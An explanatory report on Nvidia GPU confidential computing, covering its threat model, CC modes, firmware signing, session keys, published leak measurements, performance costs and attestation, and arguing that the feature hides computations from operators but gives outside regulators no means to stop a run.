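# What GPU confidential computing protects, and why it does not let outsiders stop a run

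## What does confidential computing protect, and from whom?

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that the people who control the computer cannot read or change what the software is doing. The processor provides the protection, so the protection can hold even against an administrator with every password. Chipmakers first built it into server CPUs. Nvidia then added it to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models, starting with the H100 of the Hopper generation and continuing with Blackwell. The feature is now in its third generation, on the Rubin architecture, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

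Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarize its patients' records but has no GPUs, so it rents a server full of H100s from a cloud company. The cloud company is the owner, because it bought the chips and decides how to configure them, and also the operator, because its staff run the host machines. The hospital is the tenant, because its workload runs on those machines. Nvidia is the manufacturer. It designed the chip and approves the firmware, the low-level software that the chip needs in order to start. There may also be an outside authority, which does not own, operate or rent the chips but wants a say in their use. This could be a health regulator that thinks the model is unsafe for patients, or a group of states that has agreed to limit large AI training runs.

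One organization can fill several of these roles. If the hospital bought the servers and put them in its own basement, it would be owner, operator and tenant, and would have to guard only against its own administrators. Nvidia's *Introduction* to one of its reference designs describes a different case, in which AI developers place their models on machines that the customer controls. If the hospital is the customer, it runs the hardware, and the developer wants to keep it from copying the model. Nvidia's *Primary Roles* lists the four parties that such a design has to satisfy: the model provider, the owner of the data, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software. The list does not include a regulator, as one would expect of a design for companies that want to do business without trusting each other.

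### Data in use, and what the hospital has to trust

The hospital's records are "at rest" on a disk, "in transit" on a network and "in use" while the model works on them. Encryption on disks and networks is routine, but processors generally compute on unencrypted data, so the records have to be decrypted while the model reads them. On an ordinary cloud server, an administrator who controls the hypervisor (the host software that divides one machine into several virtual machines) can read the decrypted records.

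A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The hospital's TEE consists of a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU shields from the host software, and the GPU attached to it. The standard definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation. It requires a TEE to give some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view the data or change the data or code. The Consortium's examples of unauthorized parties include the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the infrastructure. This is unusual for a security product because the cloud company that buys it is one of the parties it protects against.

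A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a design is meant to withstand, and those it leaves out. Changing the list changes what counts as a flaw. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers traditionally worried about programs running on the machine and a limited set of outsiders coming in through the network or a USB port. Developers of confidential virtual machines must also worry about the host that runs them, so data from the host, which older code could trust, could now be part of an attack.

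Much of confidential computing relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a tag for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the tag came from that private key and that nobody has changed the file since. A valid signature on firmware proves who approved it, but the firmware may still have security flaws, so the Open Compute Project, which publishes open server designs, requires a way to revoke signed firmware.

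Checking a signature helps only if the public key is genuine, and verifying that key requires another key, which must be verified in turn. This chain has to end at a root of trust, which the US standards agency NIST defines in *Hardware-Enabled Security* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In an Nvidia GPU, the root of trust is built into the silicon. It checks the firmware and uses a key fused into the chip to check the chip's identity. The hospital therefore does not need to trust the cloud company's administrators with its data, but it still has to trust Nvidia and the maker of the CPU.

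### Nvidia's goals and threat lists

Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out three goals for confidential computing. The first two are that the host must not be able to read or alter the application code and data in the tenant's virtual machine. The third is protection from basic physical attacks, so that someone who attaches a listening device to the memory bus, or to the PCIe connection between CPU and GPU, learns nothing from it. Nvidia's first H100 paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), lists the same goals and threats.

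The table gives Nvidia's list of attacks, with an example of each using the hospital's server. "In scope" means that Nvidia intends the design to defend against the attack, but doesn't guarantee that the defense will succeed.

| Attack | What it could look like | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | A cloud administrator uses the hypervisor to copy the virtual machine's memory | In scope |
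| Basic physical attack | A technician fits a recording device between CPU and GPU | In scope |
| Software rollback | The operator reinstalls old firmware that has a known hole | In scope |
| Cryptographic attack | Somebody exploits a weakness in the encryption between CPU and GPU | In scope |
| Data rollback or replay | Somebody records a valid encrypted message and sends it again later | In scope |
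| Sophisticated physical attack | A laboratory opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside | Out of scope |
| Denial of service | The operator cuts the power | Out of scope |

The design is meant to protect the hospital's secrets even from a very hostile host. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how the H100's protections work, since Nvidia publishes few of the details. By their account, the design assumes an attacker may control the boot firmware and the hypervisor, tamper with traffic to the GPU, load different firmware onto it, move it from one virtual machine to another or remove it from the server.

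Basic and sophisticated physical attacks differ by degree. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts eavesdropping on a bus, plugging a hostile device into a port and extracting leftover data from chilled memory modules as basic. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip down or probing it with an electron microscope. Gu and colleagues also exclude opening the GPU package to reach the memory inside, which they say would very likely ruin the chip.

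Nvidia promises less in its newer documentation. Its *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a guide last updated in June 2026, lists "physical attack" without qualification among the things the design does not protect against. It also lists side channels, which are leaks through traces such as timing or power consumption. The exclusion of physical attacks conflicts with the white paper's goal of stopping basic ones. The newer page may just be terser, but it belongs to a guide for running a developer's model on a customer's own machines, where the person with physical access may be the one the design has to keep out. A cautious reader would therefore plan for the narrower protection.

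The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor is an Nvidia architect, also treats the protection as partly dependent on the physical security of the data center. The hospital can probably accept that, because its cloud company has locks, guards and a reputation to lose. An outside authority that distrusts the owner can't rely on the guards, because they work for the owner. The Consortium's older paper acknowledges this kind of limit. It describes the aim as making an attack by the owner or operator not worth the effort, but a state may decide that the attack is worth it.

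Denial of service is more clearly outside what confidential computing protects against. An operator who cannot read the hospital's data can still turn the server off, and Gu and colleagues write that whoever controls the host can deny service "at will". Nertney and Mandakolathur mention cutting the GPU's power or the tenant's network access, and concede that software cannot block either. The hospital loses its run, but the operator gains no data, because the keys that protect the memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Nvidia's 2026 guide lists availability among the things for which the tenant must trust the operator, who can also refuse to launch the virtual machine.

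Nvidia makes promises about availability, but they protect the operator. The white paper describes work with cloud providers to ensure that a malicious tenant cannot leave a GPU unusable for the next customer, and it rules out the GPU's software interfering with the running of the host. So the cloud company can no longer see what the hospital is computing, but it keeps its full power to stop the computation.

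The protection also stops at the edge of the TEE. The hardware shields a program whether or not the program is secure, so patients' questions can still leak if the hospital's application writes them to an open log or the software that runs the model has a vulnerability. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing is not enough alone to secure a whole system, and advises users to adopt it only where the benefit exceeds the considerable cost of building around it.

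### Recording and enforcing

Hiding a computation from the operator is a different job from refusing to carry it out. The second job further divides into noticing that something is wrong and preventing it. The startup of an ordinary server shows the difference. When the cloud company's machine powers on, its firmware loads the bootloader, a small program that loads the core of the operating system, which then loads the drivers. Suppose an intruder has swapped the bootloader for an altered one.

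Under measured boot, the altered bootloader runs. Before handing over control, the firmware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the file changes, and sends the hash to a security chip called a trusted platform module. As Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains for the servers of its Azure cloud, software can only read the module's registers or extend them. To extend a register is to combine its old contents with the new hash and hash the result:

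new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on everything that came before it, so the intruder cannot later alter the entry for the bootloader. The evidence is reliable, but the machine still runs. According to Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard*, a main difference between the two methods is that measured boot does not halt on an error, because the checking comes later.

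Under secure boot, the altered bootloader never starts. Before running each component, the firmware checks it against a list of approved signers and fingerprints and a list of revoked ones. If an item is on both lists, the firmware treats it as revoked. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, a guide to firmware security, recommends using both methods together, and many machines do.

A record can have consequences only if somebody acts on it. In Azure, a separate service compares each server's boot record with a policy, and a server that fails gets no customer workloads and cannot communicate with the rest of the fleet. The failed server can still compute, but Microsoft can shut it out because Microsoft runs the network and the services it would connect to. The hospital could similarly check a signed report from the GPU before sending any patient data, and withhold the data if the check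 fails.

Whoever holds the keys controls enforcement. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, the holder of a server's platform key can change which software counts as approved, or turn the check off. Nvidia has the corresponding power on the GPU, because firmware without its signature will not run. A party other than the owner does enforce a rule here, but the rule covers only the firmware, not the hospital's model or anything else a customer might compute on the GPU. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes a feature that comes closer to controlling the work itself, called "authenticated launch", in which a TEE will not start a process that lacks authorization. The Consortium lists this feature as optional and says it varies from product to product.

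Suppose the health regulator decides that the hospital's model is dangerous and wants it stopped. The hospital can end its own job, and the cloud company can cut the power without seeing any patient records. The regulator can order either of them to act, but if both refuse, nothing in Nvidia's goals gives the regulator a way to make the chip stop. Nvidia designed confidential computing to control who may read or alter a computation, not who may forbid it.

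## How does an Nvidia GPU keep the cloud operator out of a workload?

The cloud company owns the GPU, and, as Gu and colleagues point out, the hospital's records have to be in plaintext in that GPU's memory. Nvidia's design therefore blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts data sent between the GPU and the hospital's confidential virtual machine (CVM). On an H100 this takes a fixed sequence of steps, and the cloud company has to carry out the first one.

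### Switching CC mode on

Nertney describes three settings for the H100. In CC-Off, it works as an ordinary GPU, with no special encryption or firewalls. In CC-On, all the protections are active. CC-On also disables the performance counters, which programmers use to find slow spots in their code, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on.

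The host chooses the setting. An administrator can set it over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage the server remotely. A memory chip attached to the GPU can store the choice, which takes effect at the next reset. Nvidia also supplies software that sets the mode automatically on machines managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running workloads across many servers.

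During the reset, the GPU locks its memory until firmware has scrubbed it. This defeats a "cold boot" attack, in which someone restarts a machine to read what the last program left in memory. The firmware also clears the registers and on-chip memory, and sets up a firewall against the host.

Suppose the cloud company switches CC mode off while the hospital's model is running. The change requires a reset, which ends the run without exposing the hospital's secrets, as a power cut would. The cloud company then has an ordinary GPU on which it can run anything it likes. The procedure doesn't require approval from Nvidia, the hospital or anyone else.

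### Booting signed firmware

A hostile operator might try to load GPU firmware that leaks data. To prevent this, each stage of the GPU's startup checks Nvidia's signature on the next. Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of the security, together with the copy engines, which move data in and out.

| Component | Main jobs in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the signature on the GSP's firmware before the GSP starts |
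| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, negotiates the session keys and receives encrypted commands from the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up the protected memory region, produces attestation reports, checks and decrypts incoming commands, wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Decrypt data on its way into protected memory and encrypt it on its way out |

The FSP starts first. Permanent code inside it checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate security controller made by Microchip checks the same firmware again. The GSP comes next. Its firmware arrives with the driver, the software inside the hospital's CVM that controls the GPU, and it comes in two parts. Gu and colleagues traced how they load:

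1. The driver places both parts in memory that the host can also reach.
2. It sends the FSP the address of the first part, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU, verifies the signature and lets it run.
4. The first part copies in the second, called the resource manager, verifies it and starts it.

The cloud company could alter either file while the file is in shared memory, but the signature check would then fail. Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia engineer who says SEC2 starts after the GSP, but they could not observe the handoff because it happens inside the chip.

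Even the division of labor between these processors is partly guesswork. Nvidia said in a 2023 talk that the FSP sets up CC mode and handles attestation, but in its patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved these jobs from one processor to the other as the design evolved. They found signs of a similar move in the driver for Blackwell, where SEC2 can start the GSP. The hospital has to trust both processors either way.

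A valid signature does not protect a workload if the firmware is an old version with a known security flaw. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, once a Hopper system has firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia does not support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

### Agreeing on session keys

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but the only wires between them run through territory that the cloud company controls. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret by sending messages that anyone may read. In the textbook version both sides know a large prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the GSP picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own secret:

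(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

An eavesdropper who records both messages has no practical way to compute the result. But the exchange alone does not prove who is at the other end, so a hostile host could pose as the GPU. The CVM therefore also obtains a signed attestation report from the chip before it sends anything secret.

The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100, of which six are for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has a separate key for each combination of the two directions of travel and the two privilege levels at which software runs. A message encrypted for one direction is therefore useless if somebody sends it back in the other.

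GPU confidential computing requires a CPU that can run a CVM, using either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The CVM holds the session keys and has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it also gets past the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.

### How a patient's record reaches the GPU

The CPU blocks every attached device from the CVM's private memory. This keeps out a malicious network card, but also the GPU. Nvidia therefore uses a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory through which the CVM and the GPU exchange encrypted data. The cloud company can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.

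When the hospital sends a patient's record to the model, the driver encrypts it inside the CVM and puts the result in the bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches it over PCIe, decrypts it and places it in the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The model then runs on plaintext, as it would on any GPU. The copy engine encrypts the answer and sends it back through the bounce buffer to the driver, which decrypts it.

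The encryption method is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It takes a key K, a message M and a number called the initialization vector (IV), and produces a ciphertext C and an authentication tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, IV, M)

The IV changes with every message, so two identical records look different once encrypted. The tag protects against tampering because the receiver computes its own tag from the ciphertext and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

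The IV also stops replays because each side keeps its own count, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. Say the hospital's record is message 41. The GPU decrypts it using 41 and moves its counter to 42. If the operator saves the message and resends it, the GPU tries to decrypt it using 42, the tags do not match, and so decryption fails.

Inside the GPU, the protection depends on access control. The firewall blocks the host from reading the protected region over PCIe. Once a compute engine has touched protected memory, the hardware also stops it from reaching any memory outside that region. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore can't write patient records into unprotected memory, where the host could read them. CC-On also disables JTAG, an electrical interface that engineers use to debug chips, and limits the baseboard management controller to anonymous information about the card's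 health.

### What the operator can still see

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University ran the most thorough outside test of these barriers so far and presented it at the MLSys conference in 2026. Their server had two 84-core AMD EPYC processors, with SEV-SNP switched on, and eight H100s. It did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they gave one H100 to one CVM. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to log each step. CUDA, the Nvidia software that programs use to access the GPU, is closed-source, so they observed it indirectly by replacing the libraries it calls with altered versions.

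Gu and colleagues measured how much the firewall hides. A GPU has many registers, small storage locations that control the hardware or report its condition, and a host can normally reach them through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. The researchers read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with CC mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
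|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable fields fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The zeros also help the tenant because an attacker cannot tell whether a register is blocked or does not exist. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the operator can manage the GPU, but it does not publish what the 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on it to explain them. Their program only read the registers, so it did not test what a hostile host could achieve by writing to the ones that remain open.

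The driver sends commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. The experiments on data in transit also found that the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers in plaintext, along with the pointers that mark which command to read next. An attacker can easily find this plaintext because the table that lists the queue's locations begins with the table's own address. A program can search memory one page at a time for a page whose first entry matches its location.

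The cloud company could use the table to follow commands as they pass and sometimes work out their types. It might also change the pointers to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues call this a possible partial loss of integrity, and they do not report carrying out such an attack.

They also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an operator who timed them could make a fair guess at their size. SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, so the signal it sends back after wiping a block of memory is unprotected, and an operator could see it and tamper with it.

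None of these leaks exposes a patient's record or the model's weights, but they could reveal when the hospital's model is busy and something about what the GPU is doing. The larger uncertainty is about CUDA, which handles the patient data, the model and the instructions that run on it. CUDA is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could see which keys it requested but had to infer how it used them, and they marked the security of that path as unknown. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended that it also encrypt the metadata.

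### What changed with Blackwell

The largest models don't fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so companies spread them over several GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. On Hopper, this weakens the protection. A mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that join them to a single CVM. It encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU, but Nvidia chose to leave traffic between GPUs in plaintext for speed. Anyone able to tap the NVLink connections inside the server could read that traffic.

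Nvidia (2025) warned in its August release notes that Protected PCIe also could not replace its encryption keys during a session. A tenant who wanted new keys had to shut down the CVM and launch another.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware built into NVLink that runs at close to the link's full speed, but the software to use it came later. The August 2025 release allowed only one B200, a Blackwell data-center GPU, per CVM. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who couldn't get NVLink working in an eight-GPU CVM later confirmed that driver version 590 had solved the problem.

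Blackwell's other addition, TEE-I/O, is meant to eliminate the bounce buffer. The CPU would verify the GPU's identity and firmware before admitting it to the trusted area, and the GPU could then read the CVM's private memory directly. Hardware at each end would encrypt the PCIe link. TEE-I/O needs support from the CPU, the GPU, any switch between them and the software that runs them, and the software is again late. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TEE-I/O among Blackwell's options in one passage and describe it as a future feature in another. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for driver 590 still listed only bounce buffers, and Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid (2026) were still using bounce buffers with driver 595 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

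Sources disagree about whether a B200 encrypts its own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that a model's weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what CC mode encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. They measured speed and took the security claims as given.

Nvidia's August 2025 release notes say that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips lie outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips. The B200's entry has no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for "GPU memories" in passing, but in their description of the data path, the GPU decrypts data before processing it. Most likely, the B200's memory holds plaintext and the tenant relies on the firewall and on the difficulty of opening the package. The difference makes sense,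 since wires on a circuit board are much easier to tap than wires inside a package. A tenant who needs encrypted GPU memory should still get a written answer from Nvidia.

### Rubin and tenant-run machines

Blackwell's protected area covers up to eight GPUs. Nvidia says that its successor, Rubin, extends the area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs and the connections among them. Nvidia announced the system at the CES trade show in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin to offer it in the second half of the year. With this system, the hospital would no longer need to trust Intel or AMD to protect the CPU's part of the workload, but it would depend on Nvidia for both the CPU and the GPU.

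Nvidia now also offers confidential bare metal, for AI laboratories that rent entire machines. The tenant runs the host software itself, and Nvidia's documentation places the infrastructure owner outside the trusted boundary. The tenant's own administrators are inside it. The owner can no longer observe the workload through the hypervisor, as it usually could, but the machines are still in its building.

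### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with the protection on and then off, on the same server with eight B200s and Intel processors. Well-configured inference (using a trained model to produce answers) lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Popular software with its standard settings lost 30 to 40%. Training on all eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer.

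The arithmetic itself runs at nearly full speed, and most of the cost comes from communication. Whenever the CPU launches a piece of work on the GPU, it sends a command through the encrypted channel. That took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. A language model produces its answer in steps, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for each user, and each step may need many launches:

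extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

In one test on a single GPU, the serving program vLLM made about 185 launches per step. The formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, a delay of 2.28.

Programmers can avoid most of this by recording a series of launches as a CUDA graph and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Another large loss comes when the serving software copies each new token back to the CPU. The GPU normally keeps working during the copy, but in CC mode it has to wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made related fixes, and the penalty on a single GPU fell below 1%.

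With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It took 11 to 18% of the raw bandwidth in the tests, so the effect on a workload depends on how much time it spends moving data between GPUs. When serving a 229-billion-parameter model, it reduced performance by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Answer length mattered more. The reduction was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the question.

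Training loses more speed because the GPUs exchange data throughout. The penalty rose to 24% when Asad and Grunseid used 8-bit numbers, because the calculations took less time and communication made up a larger share of the total.

Other measurements agree about inference but not about training. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, though its table for the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, shows throughput losses of 1 to 7.5%. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) also found that the B300 does arithmetic at practically full speed, with the losses occurring in transfers between CPU and GPU. Tinfoil (2026) reports a much wider range.

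| Source | Workload | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200, well configured | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on B200, standard settings | 30–40% of throughput |
| Nvidia | Inference on B300 | 1–7.5% of throughput |
| Tinfoil | Inference on Blackwell | About 1% to over 100% more delay between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s, 16-bit | 10–13% more time |
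| Tinfoil | Training on Blackwell | Throughput affected by 18–32% |

Tinfoil used different training software, which may explain part of the gap. A company budgeting for confidential training should probably test its own workload before relying on the 10% figure.

All these figures could understate the slowdown for a training run that spans many servers. Data centers normally speed up such runs with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory without going through the CPU. CC mode blocks it on the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, so data bound for another server has to pass through the CPUs and the bounce buffers. They did not measure how much this slows training. A hospital renting a few GPUs for inference may never notice. A company that trains a large model on its own servers would be affected most, but it has no cloud operator to keep out, so it can avoid the slowdown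 by leaving its GPUs in CC-Off.

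## What does an attestation report prove, and what happens when it fails?

The cloud company sets the CC mode, so before the hospital sends any patient records, it needs evidence that its virtual machine is using a real Nvidia GPU with the protections on. It gets this from an attestation report, a record signed by the chip of its identity, firmware and configuration.

A verifier checks the report. The verifier can be a program in the hospital's own virtual machine or an online service that Nvidia runs. The result goes to whoever decides what to do about it, called the relying party. Here that is the hospital.

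### The two keys

During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a different private key, called the device identity key, into the fuses of each H100. According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys all its copies of the private key and keeps the public key. It then issues a certificate, a signed file confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

The GPU signs its reports with another key, the attestation key. Gu and colleagues explain that the chip derives it by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a hash of some part of the firmware or settings:

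attestation key pair = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The GPU repeats this calculation at every full reset. The same chip with the same firmware always derives the same key pair, but changing the measured firmware produces a different pair. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the new public key. A signature on a report therefore identifies one particular chip and the firmware it started with.

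### From the nonce to the token

Nertney lists 30 steps for a check by Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. These are the main ones:

1. The hospital's software generates a nonce, a random number used once, and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements in a report, and signs the report with the attestation key.
3. The hospital's software sends the report, the nonce and the certificates to Nvidia's service.
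4. The service checks the certificates and the signature.
5. It compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia expects.
6. It returns a signed token that contains the results.
7. The hospital checks the token and decides whether to use the GPU.

The nonce prevents the cloud company from passing off an old report as a new one. Without it, the company could save a good report, install firmware with a known security flaw and show the hospital the saved copy. The nonce is at least 128 bits long, which allows at least 3 × 10³⁸ values, so nobody can collect a report for each value in advance.

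The verifier also has to confirm that the signing key is genuine, which it does through a chain of five certificates. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the Nvidia authority that provisions the chips signs the device's certificate. A certificate for the GPU model links that authority's own certificate to Nvidia's root certificate, where the chain ends.

Gu and colleagues watched a verifier do this inside a virtual machine. The GPU supplied the first two certificates and the driver supplied the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

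The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash, its size and the type of measurement. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. A GPU holds too many changing values for anyone to publish a correct value for each, so Nvidia measures a selection of important firmware and settings.

A hash means little until the verifier has something to compare it with. Nvidia publishes signed files of correct values, called reference integrity manifests, for its releases of the driver and the VBIOS. Anyone can look them up, and a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives the commands for doing so. The verifier fetches the two manifests that match the versions in the report. If mᵢ is the hash in record i and Rᵢ is the set of values that the manifests allow there, the measurements pass when

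mᵢ ∈ Rᵢ for every record i that the manifests cover.

Nvidia's service signs its token with a key whose certificate lasts only 24 hours, and the token has its own expiry time. Nertney also describes a policy step in which the verifier can judge a GPU to be in good condition and pass it even if some measurements do not match, provided the verifier already knows why.

### Verification at an air-gapped site

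Some sites have no internet connection at all, and Nvidia allows for them with local verification. A program in the tenant's virtual machine checks the report itself, which takes one command:

`nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local`

"Local" refers to where the comparison happens. The verifier that Gu and colleagues studied ran inside the virtual machine but still contacted Nvidia for the manifests and certificate status. An air-gapped site has to bring in copies beforehand, and these go out of date. If Nvidia revoked a GPU's certificate on the first of the month and the site updated its files on the thirtieth, the site would accept that GPU for another four weeks. Nertney acknowledges this problem and adds that the site also has to worry about whether the verifier program is intact.

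This second worry matters more for outsiders. A regulator has little reason to trust a program on somebody else's machine that prints "passed". It would do better to ask for the raw report and the certificates and run the checks itself, which it can do without the owner's help because the manifests are public.

### What the report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every entry in the token. In the current version, most entries record whether an individual check succeeded, such as whether the verifier could fetch a manifest. The table groups the important entries by the question they help answer.

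| Question | Relevant entries |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | Certificate status, hardware model, unique device ID |
| What firmware does it run? | Driver version, VBIOS version, secure boot on or off |
| Is it in the expected state? | Measurements match or fail, debugging on or off |
| Is the report fresh? | Nonce |
| What program is running, and for what purpose? | None |
| How large is the computation? | None |
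| Who owns the GPU, and who is renting it? | None |

The report can include a list of the GPU's connections to NVLink switches, which is the closest it comes to giving information about size. The list might help someone work out which GPUs are in the same server, but not whether they are all working on the same job.

The list also has no separate entry for CC mode. Nvidia also supports attestation on GPUs that are not using confidential computing, so a passing token alone does not prove that the mode is on. A tenant can query the mode from inside its virtual machine.

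An attestation report describes the GPU at one moment, and the hospital would normally request it before loading the model, when there is no computation to describe. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends that tenants who care about security attest the GPU again from time to time while their work runs, but a new report still covers only the same firmware and settings as the first one.

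### Where the hospital's software comes in

The GPU's report does not fully cover even Nvidia's own driver. The security company CENSUS examined this on a Google Cloud virtual machine with an Intel CPU and an H100. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) explains that the GPU measures the firmware that arrives with the driver, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. A malicious driver could therefore tamper with the key exchange while the GPU kept producing valid reports.

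Ruling this out requires a second attestation report, from the CPU. On Intel processors, one register in this report holds a measurement of what the virtual machine contained at launch, mainly its virtual firmware. Four more registers accumulate measurements as the machine boots and runs, as the registers of a trusted platform module do.

CENSUS tested whether a customer could predict these values. It built an image of the Ubuntu operating system, calculated what the registers should contain and started the image on Google Cloud. At least one of the runtime registers matched the prediction. CENSUS could also reproduce the launch measurement with a tool from Google. That match confirms that the machine started with Google's firmware, but it doesn't show what the firmware does, and Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code.

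The hospital could have its software add a hash of its application, or of the model, to one of the runtime registers. The CPU's report can then identify the tenant's program to a reader who already knows which hash to expect. But the tenant builds the image and decides what to measure. A regulator who receives an unfamiliar hash can't recover the program from it, and the hash of a training program doesn't show how long the program will run or on how many GPUs.

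Someone also has to tie the two reports together. Otherwise a dishonest operator might combine a good CPU report from one server with a good GPU report from another. CENSUS did it by hand:

1. A server program inside the virtual machine created a certificate, and put a hash of it into the CPU's report along with the client's nonce.
2. The client checked the report, then opened an encrypted connection to the server that held that certificate.
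3. The server confirmed that CC mode was on, attested the GPU and sent back the token from Nvidia's service over the same connection.

Intel had a service for combined attestation of the CPU and GPU, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time. In the design Intel documents, Intel's verifier checks the CPU and Nvidia's independently checks the GPU. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026) proposes a single format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

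Attestation depends on the chipmakers' honesty. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key, so it could sign a false report that would pass every check, though CENSUS considers such abuse unlikely. Nvidia's practice of destroying its copies of the device keys should make it harder for Nvidia to forge a report, but Nvidia still runs the authority that decides which keys count as genuine. A hospital can probably accept the risk of a chipmaker forging reports, but a state that distrusts the chipmaker's home government may not.

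### Who makes the GPU ready

In CC mode, the GPU does not accept programs until someone sets it to a "ready" state. Gu and colleagues write that the user "can choose" to do this once the attestation checks have succeeded. Nertney and Mandakolathur, however, write that CUDA programs may run only after attestation has succeeded, which sounds as if the chip enforces the result.

Nvidia's current documentation supports Gu and colleagues. According to the guide to Nvidia's attestation software, the GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation". The user has to set the state, or else the control plane, the software that manages the machines. An administrator does so with this command:

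`sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

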